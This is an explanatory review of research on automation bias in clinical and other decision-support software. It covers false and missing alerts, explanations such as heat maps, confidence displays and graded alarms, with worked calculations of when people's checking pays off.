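The two systems differed in more than their false-alert rates. The developers trained the later version on images of 8,756 polyps, compared with 3,121 for the prototype, so it may have been better at marking difficult polyps. A test in which both systems found every polyp could not show whether it was. The researchers also did not assign patients at random. Only six of the twelve examination rooms had the software, so whether a patient had it depended on the room. The study supports reducing false alerts, but it does not isolate their effect.

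To reduce false alerts, the developers trained the later version only on sharp images and added a filter to its output. The biggest reduction was in alerts lasting between a tenth of a second and one second, which fell from 117 to 11 in the test videos. Alerts of this length are long enough to attract an endoscopist's attention but often too short for the endoscopist to assess. But the later version took about a second to mark a polyp, compared with half a second for the prototype.

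Hospitals have tried several ways of reducing drug alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a collection of case studies by health-care leaders, describes machine-learning software at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It gave close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. Taken literally, these figures imply about a twentieth as many relevant alerts. This could still be an improvement if doctors had ignored most of the old alerts, but that depends on how many dangerous prescriptions now go unmarked. The software can also find errors that older rules miss. At two medical centres in Boston, the existing system would not have produced 68% of the software's alerts.

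*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists three other approaches: sorting alerts into tiers by severity, requiring a reason before a doctor can dismiss a severe alert, and using software that learns from each doctor's responses which alerts to hide. All three have proved feasible in studies at single sites, which is weak evidence that they make patients safer. If a doctor dismisses correct alerts out of habit, software that learns from those responses will hide them.

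More false alerts do not always make people respond less to a system. In a driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was highly reliable. The paper also cites a study in which ignoring an unreliable warning system left drivers less affected when it failed to warn them of a hazard. Reducing false alerts may therefore make people pay more attention to alerts but leave them less prepared for hazards that trigger no alert.

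### When no alert appears

Alberdi and colleagues argue that people are often wrong to attribute omission errors to complacency, which implies too much trust in the software or too little effort. They describe three ways software can cause people to miss more targets. A radiologist may stop searching before examining the whole mammogram, or may require stronger evidence before acting on a suspicious area that has no prompt. The radiologist may also treat prompts as diagnoses and take a missing prompt as evidence that an area is harmless.

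Time spent on false alerts can cut a search short even when the radiologist distrusts the software. Alberdi and colleagues also cite an argument by Wickens and Dixon that people with heavy workloads may knowingly depend on imperfect software to save attention for other tasks. This may be a sensible way to divide their effort.

A limit on recalls can raise a radiologist's threshold even without any misplaced trust. Suppose a screening service can recall only 40 of every 1,000 women. A radiologist working alone recalls the 40 whose mammograms look most suspicious. Because of the software's prompts, the radiologist recalls ten other women and, to stay within the limit, drops the ten least suspicious of the original 40. If three of the added women have cancer and one of the dropped women does, the service finds two more cancers overall but misses one that the radiologist would have caught alone.

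This example also shows how an average improvement can hide harm to some patients. Alberdi and colleagues warn that software may shift risk from one group to another, for instance by reducing it for the average patient while increasing it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. In their research on breast screening, software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases.

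People can treat prompts as diagnoses without trusting the software much. When a mammogram is hard to interpret and the radiologist has nothing better to go on, a missing prompt may sway the decision. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this, and say that automation bias could coexist with mammogram readers' reported distrust of the software.

Software can fail on the same cases that people find difficult. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that doctors diagnosed after a screening mammogram had appeared normal. In 15 of them, the AI had either given the mammogram a low risk score or marked a different part of the breast. The women had a history of breast surgery or had markers left from a biopsy, so the figure may not apply to ordinary screening. But it shows that when doctors are unsure about part of an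 image, the lack of an AI mark there is weak evidence that it is normal.

Training people to be less complacent would not help a radiologist who runs out of time or has to keep within a limit on recalls. Having people record a judgement before they see the software's output could encourage a fuller search. But Alberdi and colleagues point out that it may not help if the main problem is a raised threshold, because someone who expects the software to prompt them about borderline cases may already be stricter when recording that first judgement. Alberdi and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, adjustable settings, so that organisations can change the software and how people use it after seeing its effects in practice.

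### Errors after missing and wrong drug alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured how much missing and wrong alerts can affect people told to check them. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one clearly unsafe prescription, such as a harmful dose or a drug that interacts dangerously with another.

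For three patients, the software correctly warned about the unsafe prescription. For another three, it missed the unsafe prescription and falsely flagged a safe one. For the remaining three, the researchers switched it off and told the students to use the drug reference to find errors. Patients were randomly assigned to these conditions.

| | No software checks | Correct alerts | Missing and false alerts |
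|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the unsafe prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students withheld the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Both effects were large, even though the researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always check the drug reference. The students could open the reference directly from an alert or from the ordering screen, so easy access was not enough to prevent either effect. Checking did seem to help some students, who often cited the reference as their reason for dismissing a false alert.

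The figure for missed errors may partly reflect the false alert shown for the same patient. A student who responded to that alert might have assumed that they had dealt with the patient's only problem and stopped looking. Measuring the separate effect of missing alerts would require an experiment without false alerts. Experienced doctors might also do better than these students, most of whom rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair.

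Even so, alerts could reduce the total number of missed errors without being very accurate. A correct alert lowered the miss rate by 40.8 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 28.7. If p is the share of unsafe prescriptions that the software marks, the benefit and harm balance when:

40.8 × p = 28.7 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.41

At these rates, software that marked more than about 41% of unsafe prescriptions would reduce missed errors overall. This calculation leaves out safe drugs that doctors wrongly withhold. It also assumes that people respond the same way whatever the software's accuracy, which is doubtful. Lyell and colleagues warn that people are less likely to notice the failures of highly accurate systems.

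The experiment measured the size of the effect but not its cause. Some students may have skipped the drug reference, while others may have opened it but missed the relevant information. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after looking at everything they needed to recognise the mistake. They also report that others have had little success with letting people experience the system's failures, teaching them about automation bias, or prompting them to check. The strong warning that Kunar and Watson tested also did not reduce missed cancers on images without a box.

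### Designing what people see when there is no alert

When software finds nothing suspicious in an image, it can leave the image unmarked or label it as normal. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) compared these designs in four experiments with 152 people, none of them expert readers. Participants searched 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. In two experiments, a message such as "Cancer Present" appeared only beside images that the software flagged as suspicious. In the other two, the remaining images also had a message, either "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely."

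Participants missed more cancers when every image had a message. They missed more of the cancers that the software had failed to flag than of those it had flagged, and this gap was also larger when every image had a message. This is a reason for caution about the "normal" labels in the German breast-screening study, since an explicit label may discourage a careful search more than the absence of an alert does. Participants missed the fewest cancers when a definite "Cancer Present" message appeared only beside suspicious images, and this design did not increase false calls.

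The evidence for leaving images unlabelled is limited. Each design had a separate group of participants, and no group worked without software. In one experiment, people who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more cancers when the message appeared than when it did not. This reversal contributed to the apparent advantage of showing fewer messages, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain it.

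Designers can also delay the marks until people have searched without them. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers overall with delayed marks than with marks shown from the start, and false calls did not increase. Delaying the marks also worked better than letting people choose whether to see them after a first search. But people missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the marks came later, compared with 6% when they were there from the start. The overall gain must therefore have come from cancers the software left unmarked or from images on which it marked the wrong place.

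## Do explanations of machine output reduce over-reliance?

An explanation is information about why a machine gave its output, such as a coloured map of the image areas that influenced it most. Designers hope that people will reject an answer when they see that the reasoning behind it is poor. Explanations have had this effect in experiments where they made an error easy to see. In many other experiments, people accepted wrong answers about as readily with an explanation as without one, and sometimes more readily.

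### What each kind of explanation lets a person check

Most explanations are local, which means that they concern a single output. The table lists four common kinds.

| Kind | What it shows | What a person can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Parts of an image that most influenced the output | Whether those parts are relevant | Whether the software interpreted them correctly |
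| Feature weights | How much each item of data raised or lowered the output | Whether the data are correct and ought to matter | Whether the weights are the right size |
| Similar cases | Past cases with known outcomes | Whether they resemble this case in the ways that matter | Whether this case will turn out the same way |
| Stated reasons | An argument for the output | Whether the facts are true and the conclusion follows | Whether another answer has a better argument |

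Suppose a program puts the average patient's risk of a complication at 20% and a particular patient's risk at 55%. SHAP, a popular method of calculating feature weights, divides the 35-point difference among the patient's data. It might attribute 20 points to age, 10 to blood pressure and 5 to a blood test. A doctor who knows that the blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff can discount those 10 points, but cannot tell from the weights whether age should have added 20 points or only 5.

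SHAP is a "post hoc" method, meaning it analyses a model after training. Such methods often only approximate what the model does, so an odd explanation may reflect a poor approximation rather than poor reasoning by the model. They are still the usual choice in medicine. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical software, and more than 80% of them used post hoc methods.

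A global explanation describes the software as a whole. For example, a "model card" lists a model's training data and known weaknesses. Global explanations can help people decide which outputs to check, but they don't make any particular output easier to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites one study in which model cards reduced automation bias and others in which global explanations had no effect.

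### What a heat map does not show

A chest X-ray might show a white patch at the base of one lung. The software reports pneumonia, and the heat map colours the patch red. The patch could be pneumonia or fluid caused by heart failure. The heat map might look the same in both cases, because it shows only which part of the image influenced the answer. The doctor still has to work out what the patch is, as they would without the map.

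A heat map is more informative when it highlights an irrelevant area. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article by Malcom and Smith, describes models that researchers deliberately trained to be biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but not a sign of pneumonia.

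A doctor who notices this could infer that the software is responding to the patient's age. The answer might still be right, though, since some 80-year-olds with breathing problems do have pneumonia. The heat map gives the doctor a reason to disregard the software, but the doctor must then diagnose the patient unaided.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, though not always consciously. A simple version of this idea uses three quantities. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong output, and k the cost of checking. If a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when:

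p × L > k

An explanation can make machine output easier to check. It can also make the output more persuasive, so that people think an error is less likely even if the true chance of error stays the same.

Suppose software extracts figures from long documents and gets 10% of them wrong. A clerk needs 3 minutes to find and check a figure. An error in an ordinary figure takes 20 minutes to sort out later, and an error in an important one takes 60. One explanation highlights the sentence that the figure came from, which cuts checking to half a minute. Another describes the software's advanced methods. Checking still takes 3 minutes, but the clerk comes to believe that only 2% of the figures are wrong.

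| | Time to check | Chance of error, as the clerk sees it | Expected cost of not checking | Does the clerk check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary figure, no explanation | 3 minutes | 10% | 2 minutes | No |
| Ordinary figure, source highlighted | 0.5 minutes | 10% | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Important figure, no explanation | 3 minutes | 10% | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Important figure, methods described | 3 minutes | 2% | 1.2 minutes | No |

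If the clerk checked none of 1,000 ordinary figures, the 100 errors among them would lead to 2,000 minutes of lost time. With the sources highlighted, the clerk can find all 100 in 500 minutes. With no explanation, the clerk would spend 3,000 minutes checking 1,000 important figures. The description of the software's methods persuades the clerk to stop checking, and the 100 errors then lead to 6,000 minutes of lost time.

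Highlighting the source would also save time on the important figures, but it wouldn't reduce over-reliance there, because the clerk was already checking them. A useful explanation can therefore show no effect on over-reliance in an experiment.

The calculation leaves out limits on people's time and attention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people may accept output without checking it when a task requires more thought than they can spare. A clerk with 1,000 figures to approve by the end of the day cannot spend 3 minutes on each, however serious the errors are.

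### Explanations that support wrong answers

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. In a task like this, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will improve their accuracy, even if they become no better at recognising bad advice.

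Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some people worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text in the reviews and a short written argument in the logic questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

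For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer were right 88%. People with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but the explanation added no measurable benefit. Explanations also had no significant benefit in the other two tasks.

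These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and the results differed between the two. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people did about 5% better with an explanation of its answer than with its confidence alone.

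The exception may be due to differences between the AI's errors and people's, since most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become more cautious. Only two of the three tasks fit well with the claim researchers often cite this paper for, that explanations make people accept AI advice whether it is right or wrong.

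The logic questions show how an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. The researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style and at a similar length. Participants could not tell from an argument's style whether the answer was right, and finding a flaw in the argument could take as much thought as answering the question unaided.

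The researchers also tried showing evidence for the two most likely answers. In a pilot test, this led to less over-reliance than explaining only the AI's top answer. In the main experiment, an "adaptive" design explained both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Recognising that the AI may be wrong does not improve accuracy much if people cannot work out the right answer.

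### Explanations that expose errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues used a task in which an explanation could make an error visible. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path passed through a wall.

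The first of five studies involved 340 people and three sizes of maze. Without the path, people over-relied on the AI more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference in the small or medium mazes, but in the largest, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and appeared to improve overall accuracy.

This fits the idea that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the output easier to check. Following a highlighted path takes much less effort than solving a large maze from scratch, but only a little less than solving a small one. The same idea could explain why earlier experiments found no benefit, since checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task.

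The other studies varied the cost and benefit of checking more directly:

- Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than showing the exit alone. Participants had to trace each step through the maze themselves.
- When the path turned blue after passing through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw only three wrong suggestions.
- People over-relied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned 1 cent.
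- People placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable test. A path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct, whereas a heat map on an X-ray doesn't prove that the software's answer is correct. The researchers also ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but real software can give a wrong answer with a plausible explanation.

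The blue path is even less realistic, because software that could identify exactly where its path went wrong could correct the answer itself. Still, the maze studies suggest that designers could usefully ask whether an explanation would look different if the answer were wrong. A link from an extracted figure to its source often would, because the person can see whether the two match, but an argument written to support whichever answer the software chose might not.

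### Tests with clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps helped clinicians recognise biased software. The trial involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

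Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73.0% that clinicians achieved without AI.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
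| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could therefore have prevented a good part of the harm or made it slightly worse. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

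The heat maps sometimes highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, which were clues to the bias. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Someone who expects a heat map to show signs of disease may not realise that a highlighted bone is a reason to doubt the prediction.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists read mammograms. Heat maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but tended to promote over-diagnosis when it was wrong, possibly because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. Overall, however, the groups did not differ significantly.

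Other tests suggest that clinicians benefit from accurate advice whether or not it comes with an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. These averages combine right and wrong predictions, so they do not show whether the heat map helped the neurosurgeons reject the wrong ones.

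The type of explanation may matter little when the advice is useful. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 experiment, 121 participants used an AI system to help diagnose strep throat remotely. One group saw feature weights, another saw similar cases, and a third saw only information about the system's performance. All three groups had detection rates of 60% to 62%, compared with 10% when participants used a conventional scoring rule.

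None of these studies separates the information in an explanation from its persuasive effect. Researchers can do this by secretly replacing real explanations with meaningless ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did so in ten insulin-dosing cases by shuffling the feature weights so that they no longer matched the right data. If clinicians follow advice as readily with shuffled weights as with real ones, they are probably not using the weights to check it.

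### What reviews have concluded

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Some explanations are too complicated to use, while others are so simple that they reassure people without helping them check the output.

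Several experiments involved realistic professional tasks. In one, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none of four types of explanation significantly improved their ability to spot wrong recommendations. In another, 220 psychiatrists chose antidepressants with the help of recommendations, and simple explanations with little information were particularly misleading when the recommendation was wrong. In a personnel selection experiment with 1,403 people, complex explanations increased mental effort and made information harder to process.

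The conclusion is reasonable, but the number of studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only about a third of the 35 experiments tested explanations, and Romeo and Conti did not pool those results. They also excluded conference papers, including the well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The review therefore misses relevant work, but its conclusion does not depend on that experiment.

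The maze studies favour simple explanations, while in the meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that demanded more thought reduced over-reliance. These results are compatible, although Romeo and Conti see an apparent contradiction between them. Both approaches make checking an answer more attractive relative to accepting it. Making people wait or decide first makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, and a clear explanation makes the answer easier to check.

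Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses. But the explanations often added mental effort and did not match the way clinicians reason. Most of the evaluations had fewer than 25 clinicians. Greater trust does not show that clinicians relied on the software more appropriately.

### When correcting an error takes effort

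Even when an error is easy to find, people may have little incentive to look for it if they must then correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* by having 2,784 online participants check greenhouse-gas emissions figures. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. They could compare the figure with the table on the same screen before marking it correct or incorrect.

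About half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test the effect of first impressions. The researchers then scored participants on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

The extra work of having to enter a correct value made participants more inclined to accept the AI's figures. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants found no significant effect on accuracy.

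The same could happen if people have to give a reason only when they dismiss an alert. Whether this does harm depends on which mistake is more serious. A hospital might accept some unnecessary questions about correct prescriptions to avoid missing one dangerous dose.

The cost of correction can be added to the earlier calculation. If correcting an error costs r, checking is worthwhile when:

p × (L − r) > k

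In the example of the clerk, finding an error in an ordinary figure saves the clerk 20 minutes. If correcting the error took 16 minutes, the clerk would save only 4 minutes for each error found, or an average of 0.4 minutes for each figure checked. That is less than the half-minute it takes to check a figure with its source highlighted, so the clerk would have no reason to check.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first rejects, so that rejecting a figure would take no more effort than accepting it. They did not test this arrangement, which would require a second person to become familiar with each rejected case.

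### Do unmotivated participants explain the results?

Many experiments on explanations use online workers who earn a small fee and have no stake in the answer. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that this may explain much of the automation bias found in these experiments. Of the studies in their survey that found automation bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unrelated to their work.

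Three more studies, in which experts did tasks that matched their work, found much weaker evidence of automation bias. Four others, also with experts on suitable tasks, found none. The survey counts nine studies with automation bias but describes ten. The pattern is clear, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of motivation and knowledge, because experts usually have more of both. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something in front of them.

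Bonuses test motivation more directly. The larger bonus in the maze study reduced over-reliance, which suggests that some participants had been accepting answers to save effort. Beck and colleagues found no effect when they offered an extra £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants. That was a much weaker incentive, because most participants could expect nothing however carefully they worked.

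Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not improve overall accuracy, and low motivation cannot easily explain this result. They paid participants 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, plus 50 cents if their accuracy exceeded 90% or a dollar if it exceeded 95%. The AI was right only 84% of the time, so anyone who simply followed it would miss both bonuses.

Machine output can also mislead experts on familiar tasks. The biased models misled clinicians diagnosing a common problem, and wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. These participants had the relevant knowledge, though they may have taken less care than they would with a real patient.

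Experts may also accept advice because it agrees with what they already think. Romeo and Conti describe three studies, including one with 124 police officers, whose results suggest that people favour such recommendations. These people may look resistant to automation bias because they reject advice they disagree with. But if they have made the same mistake as the software, an explanation may only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

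More effort also has limited value when people do not know what to look for. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Highlighting the source of a figure could make a copying error easier to spot, but a person who does not know the reporting rules could look at the source and still accept the wrong figure.

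## Does showing the machine's confidence help?

A confidence display is a number, word or colour that shows how likely a machine's output is to be right. It can help people decide which outputs to check, whereas an explanation gives them something to check. In the earlier example of the clerk, checking all 1,000 ordinary figures to catch 100 errors would have taken more time than it saved. Suppose the software marks 200 of the figures "60% sure" and 800 "97.5% sure", and these percentages are accurate. The 200 doubtful figures then contain 80 errors and the other 800 contain 20. Checking the 200 takes 600 minutes and saves 1,600, while checking the 800 would take 2,400 minutes and save only 400.

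In experiments, people usually accept output less often when the machine shows low confidence in it. But they tend to reject more correct output as well as more wrong output, so their decisions often improve little or not at all.

### What a confidence figure means

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the output is right. Of outputs marked 80%, about 80% should be right. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, for which researchers group outputs with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

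expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of outputs in group × |accuracy − confidence|)

Suppose software assigns 90% confidence to 100 outputs and 60% confidence to another 100, and that 80 of the first group and 55 of the second are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 7.5 points. The software is overconfident because its accuracy is below its stated confidence in both groups.

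A confidence figure can be calibrated and still not help people decide which outputs to check. A program that is right 75% of the time could mark every output 75% and be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would only reflect the program's overall reliability. To guide checking, confidence has to vary from case to case and be lower when the output is wrong.

Telling people how reliable an aid is overall can change how often they accept its advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), people were told how reliable an aid was before they used it. They accepted 93% of correct advice from a highly reliable aid and 88% from a less reliable one, but the difference disappeared when the screen showed more of the aid's reasoning. Reliability had no significant overall effect on how often people rejected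 wrong advice.

### Pilots and low-confidence advice

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a flight simulator with an aid that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

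The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Pilots commonly reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was therefore a fairly good strategy, although it meant losing the quarter that was right.

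The result may not apply to most confidence displays, because few would attach a label to advice that is usually wrong. If there are only two options, designers could have the program recommend the other one instead. A low-confidence label more typically means the advice is probably right but needs checking, which is harder to act on.

### Choosing between uninhabited vehicles

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels of this more typical kind. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and on conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had been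 right.

The researchers varied two features of the display. For half the missions, each participant saw a less transparent version that showed how much weight the software gave each factor. For the other half, the display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor and how it calculated the scores. If the software had overlooked the rain, for instance, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. The other feature was a label showing whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which 67 participants saw and 64 did not. The researchers explained that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and the recommendations were right at those rates.

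| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent, no confidence | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Less transparent, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| More transparent, no confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| More transparent, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

The more transparent display helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong, with or without confidence labels. They also made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. But the improvement in discrimination came entirely from accepting more of the right advice. Participants still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, even though the transparent display contained the information that exposed the error. They also became more inclined to agree with the software in general.

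The confidence labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, but participants did use them. The next table gives the average results for 50 missions with each label, for the people who saw the labels. The d′ and leaning values are averages across participants, and a more negative leaning means a stronger tendency to accept.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
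|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 26 of 30 (87%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 20 (26%) | 2 of 5 (36%) |
| Leaning (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Correct decisions | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Participants accepted more advice, both right and wrong, when the label was "highly confident", but they were no better at telling the two apart. They made more correct decisions on those missions mainly because more of the advice was right. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the labels had no overall effect because the two kinds of mission were equally common, so higher acceptance on one kind offset lower acceptance on the other.

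Leaning further towards high-confidence advice is sensible. With two options, advice with a 60% chance of being right has odds of 1.5 to 1 in its favour, and advice with a 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1. A person should reject the advice only if their own evidence for the other vehicle is stronger than those odds. In the standard signal detection model, someone who could discriminate as well as these participants, and who leaned towards the advice by the ideal amount, would make about 86 correct decisions in 100 without the labels and 88 with them. Even perfect use of the labels would therefore have added only about two correct decisions in 100. The ideal user would also have accepted more of the wrong high-confidence advice than the participants did, because so little of the high-confidence advice was wrong.

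The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to examine the software's reasoning and so make the transparent display more useful. Participants took longer over correct decisions when they saw this label (12.0 seconds compared with 10.3), but the labels affected accuracy about equally with either display. The participants were students with no other task, so professionals working under pressure might respond differently.

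### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm can show confidence through its colour. A yes-or-no alarm is green or red, while a graded alarm might add yellow for a possible fault. Designers hope people will take red alarms more seriously if doubtful cases appear in yellow.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals while responding to alarms about faulty containers. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, and every version of the alarm gave 68 alerts. The students could not inspect a container, so they decided whether to repair it based only on the alarm. They knew how often each colour indicated a real fault.

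The table shows how many alerts the students acted on. The last two rows are estimates based on these counts and the share of alerts of each colour that were real, assuming students could not tell real from false alerts of the same colour.

| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alerts acted on | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber alerts acted on | – | – | 12 of 18 |
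| Yellow alerts acted on | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Real faults ignored (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |

The students made significantly fewer needless repairs with graded alarms, but the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. Graded alarms helped because the colours gave the students information they could not get any other way. In the vehicle experiment, participants could examine the underlying data themselves, so a label gave them less new information.

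Graded alarms can be more useful when people can check the raw data. In a similar simulation, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that being able to check helped people make better decisions about both yes-or-no and graded alarms. It worsened their performance on their other task with yes-or-no alarms, but not with graded ones, perhaps because the colours helped them avoid unnecessary checks. However, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no advantage for graded alarms when checking was more demanding.

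The benefit may not require extra levels. The students with three colours ignored almost every yellow alert, so they were in effect using a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, therefore tested a strict yes-or-no alarm as well as a four-level one (green, yellow, amber and red). Both helped people tell real faults from false alerts better than a yes-or-no alarm with a low threshold did. People also missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though it left more faults unmarked than the other systems did. They must have acted on enough additional real alerts to make up for this.

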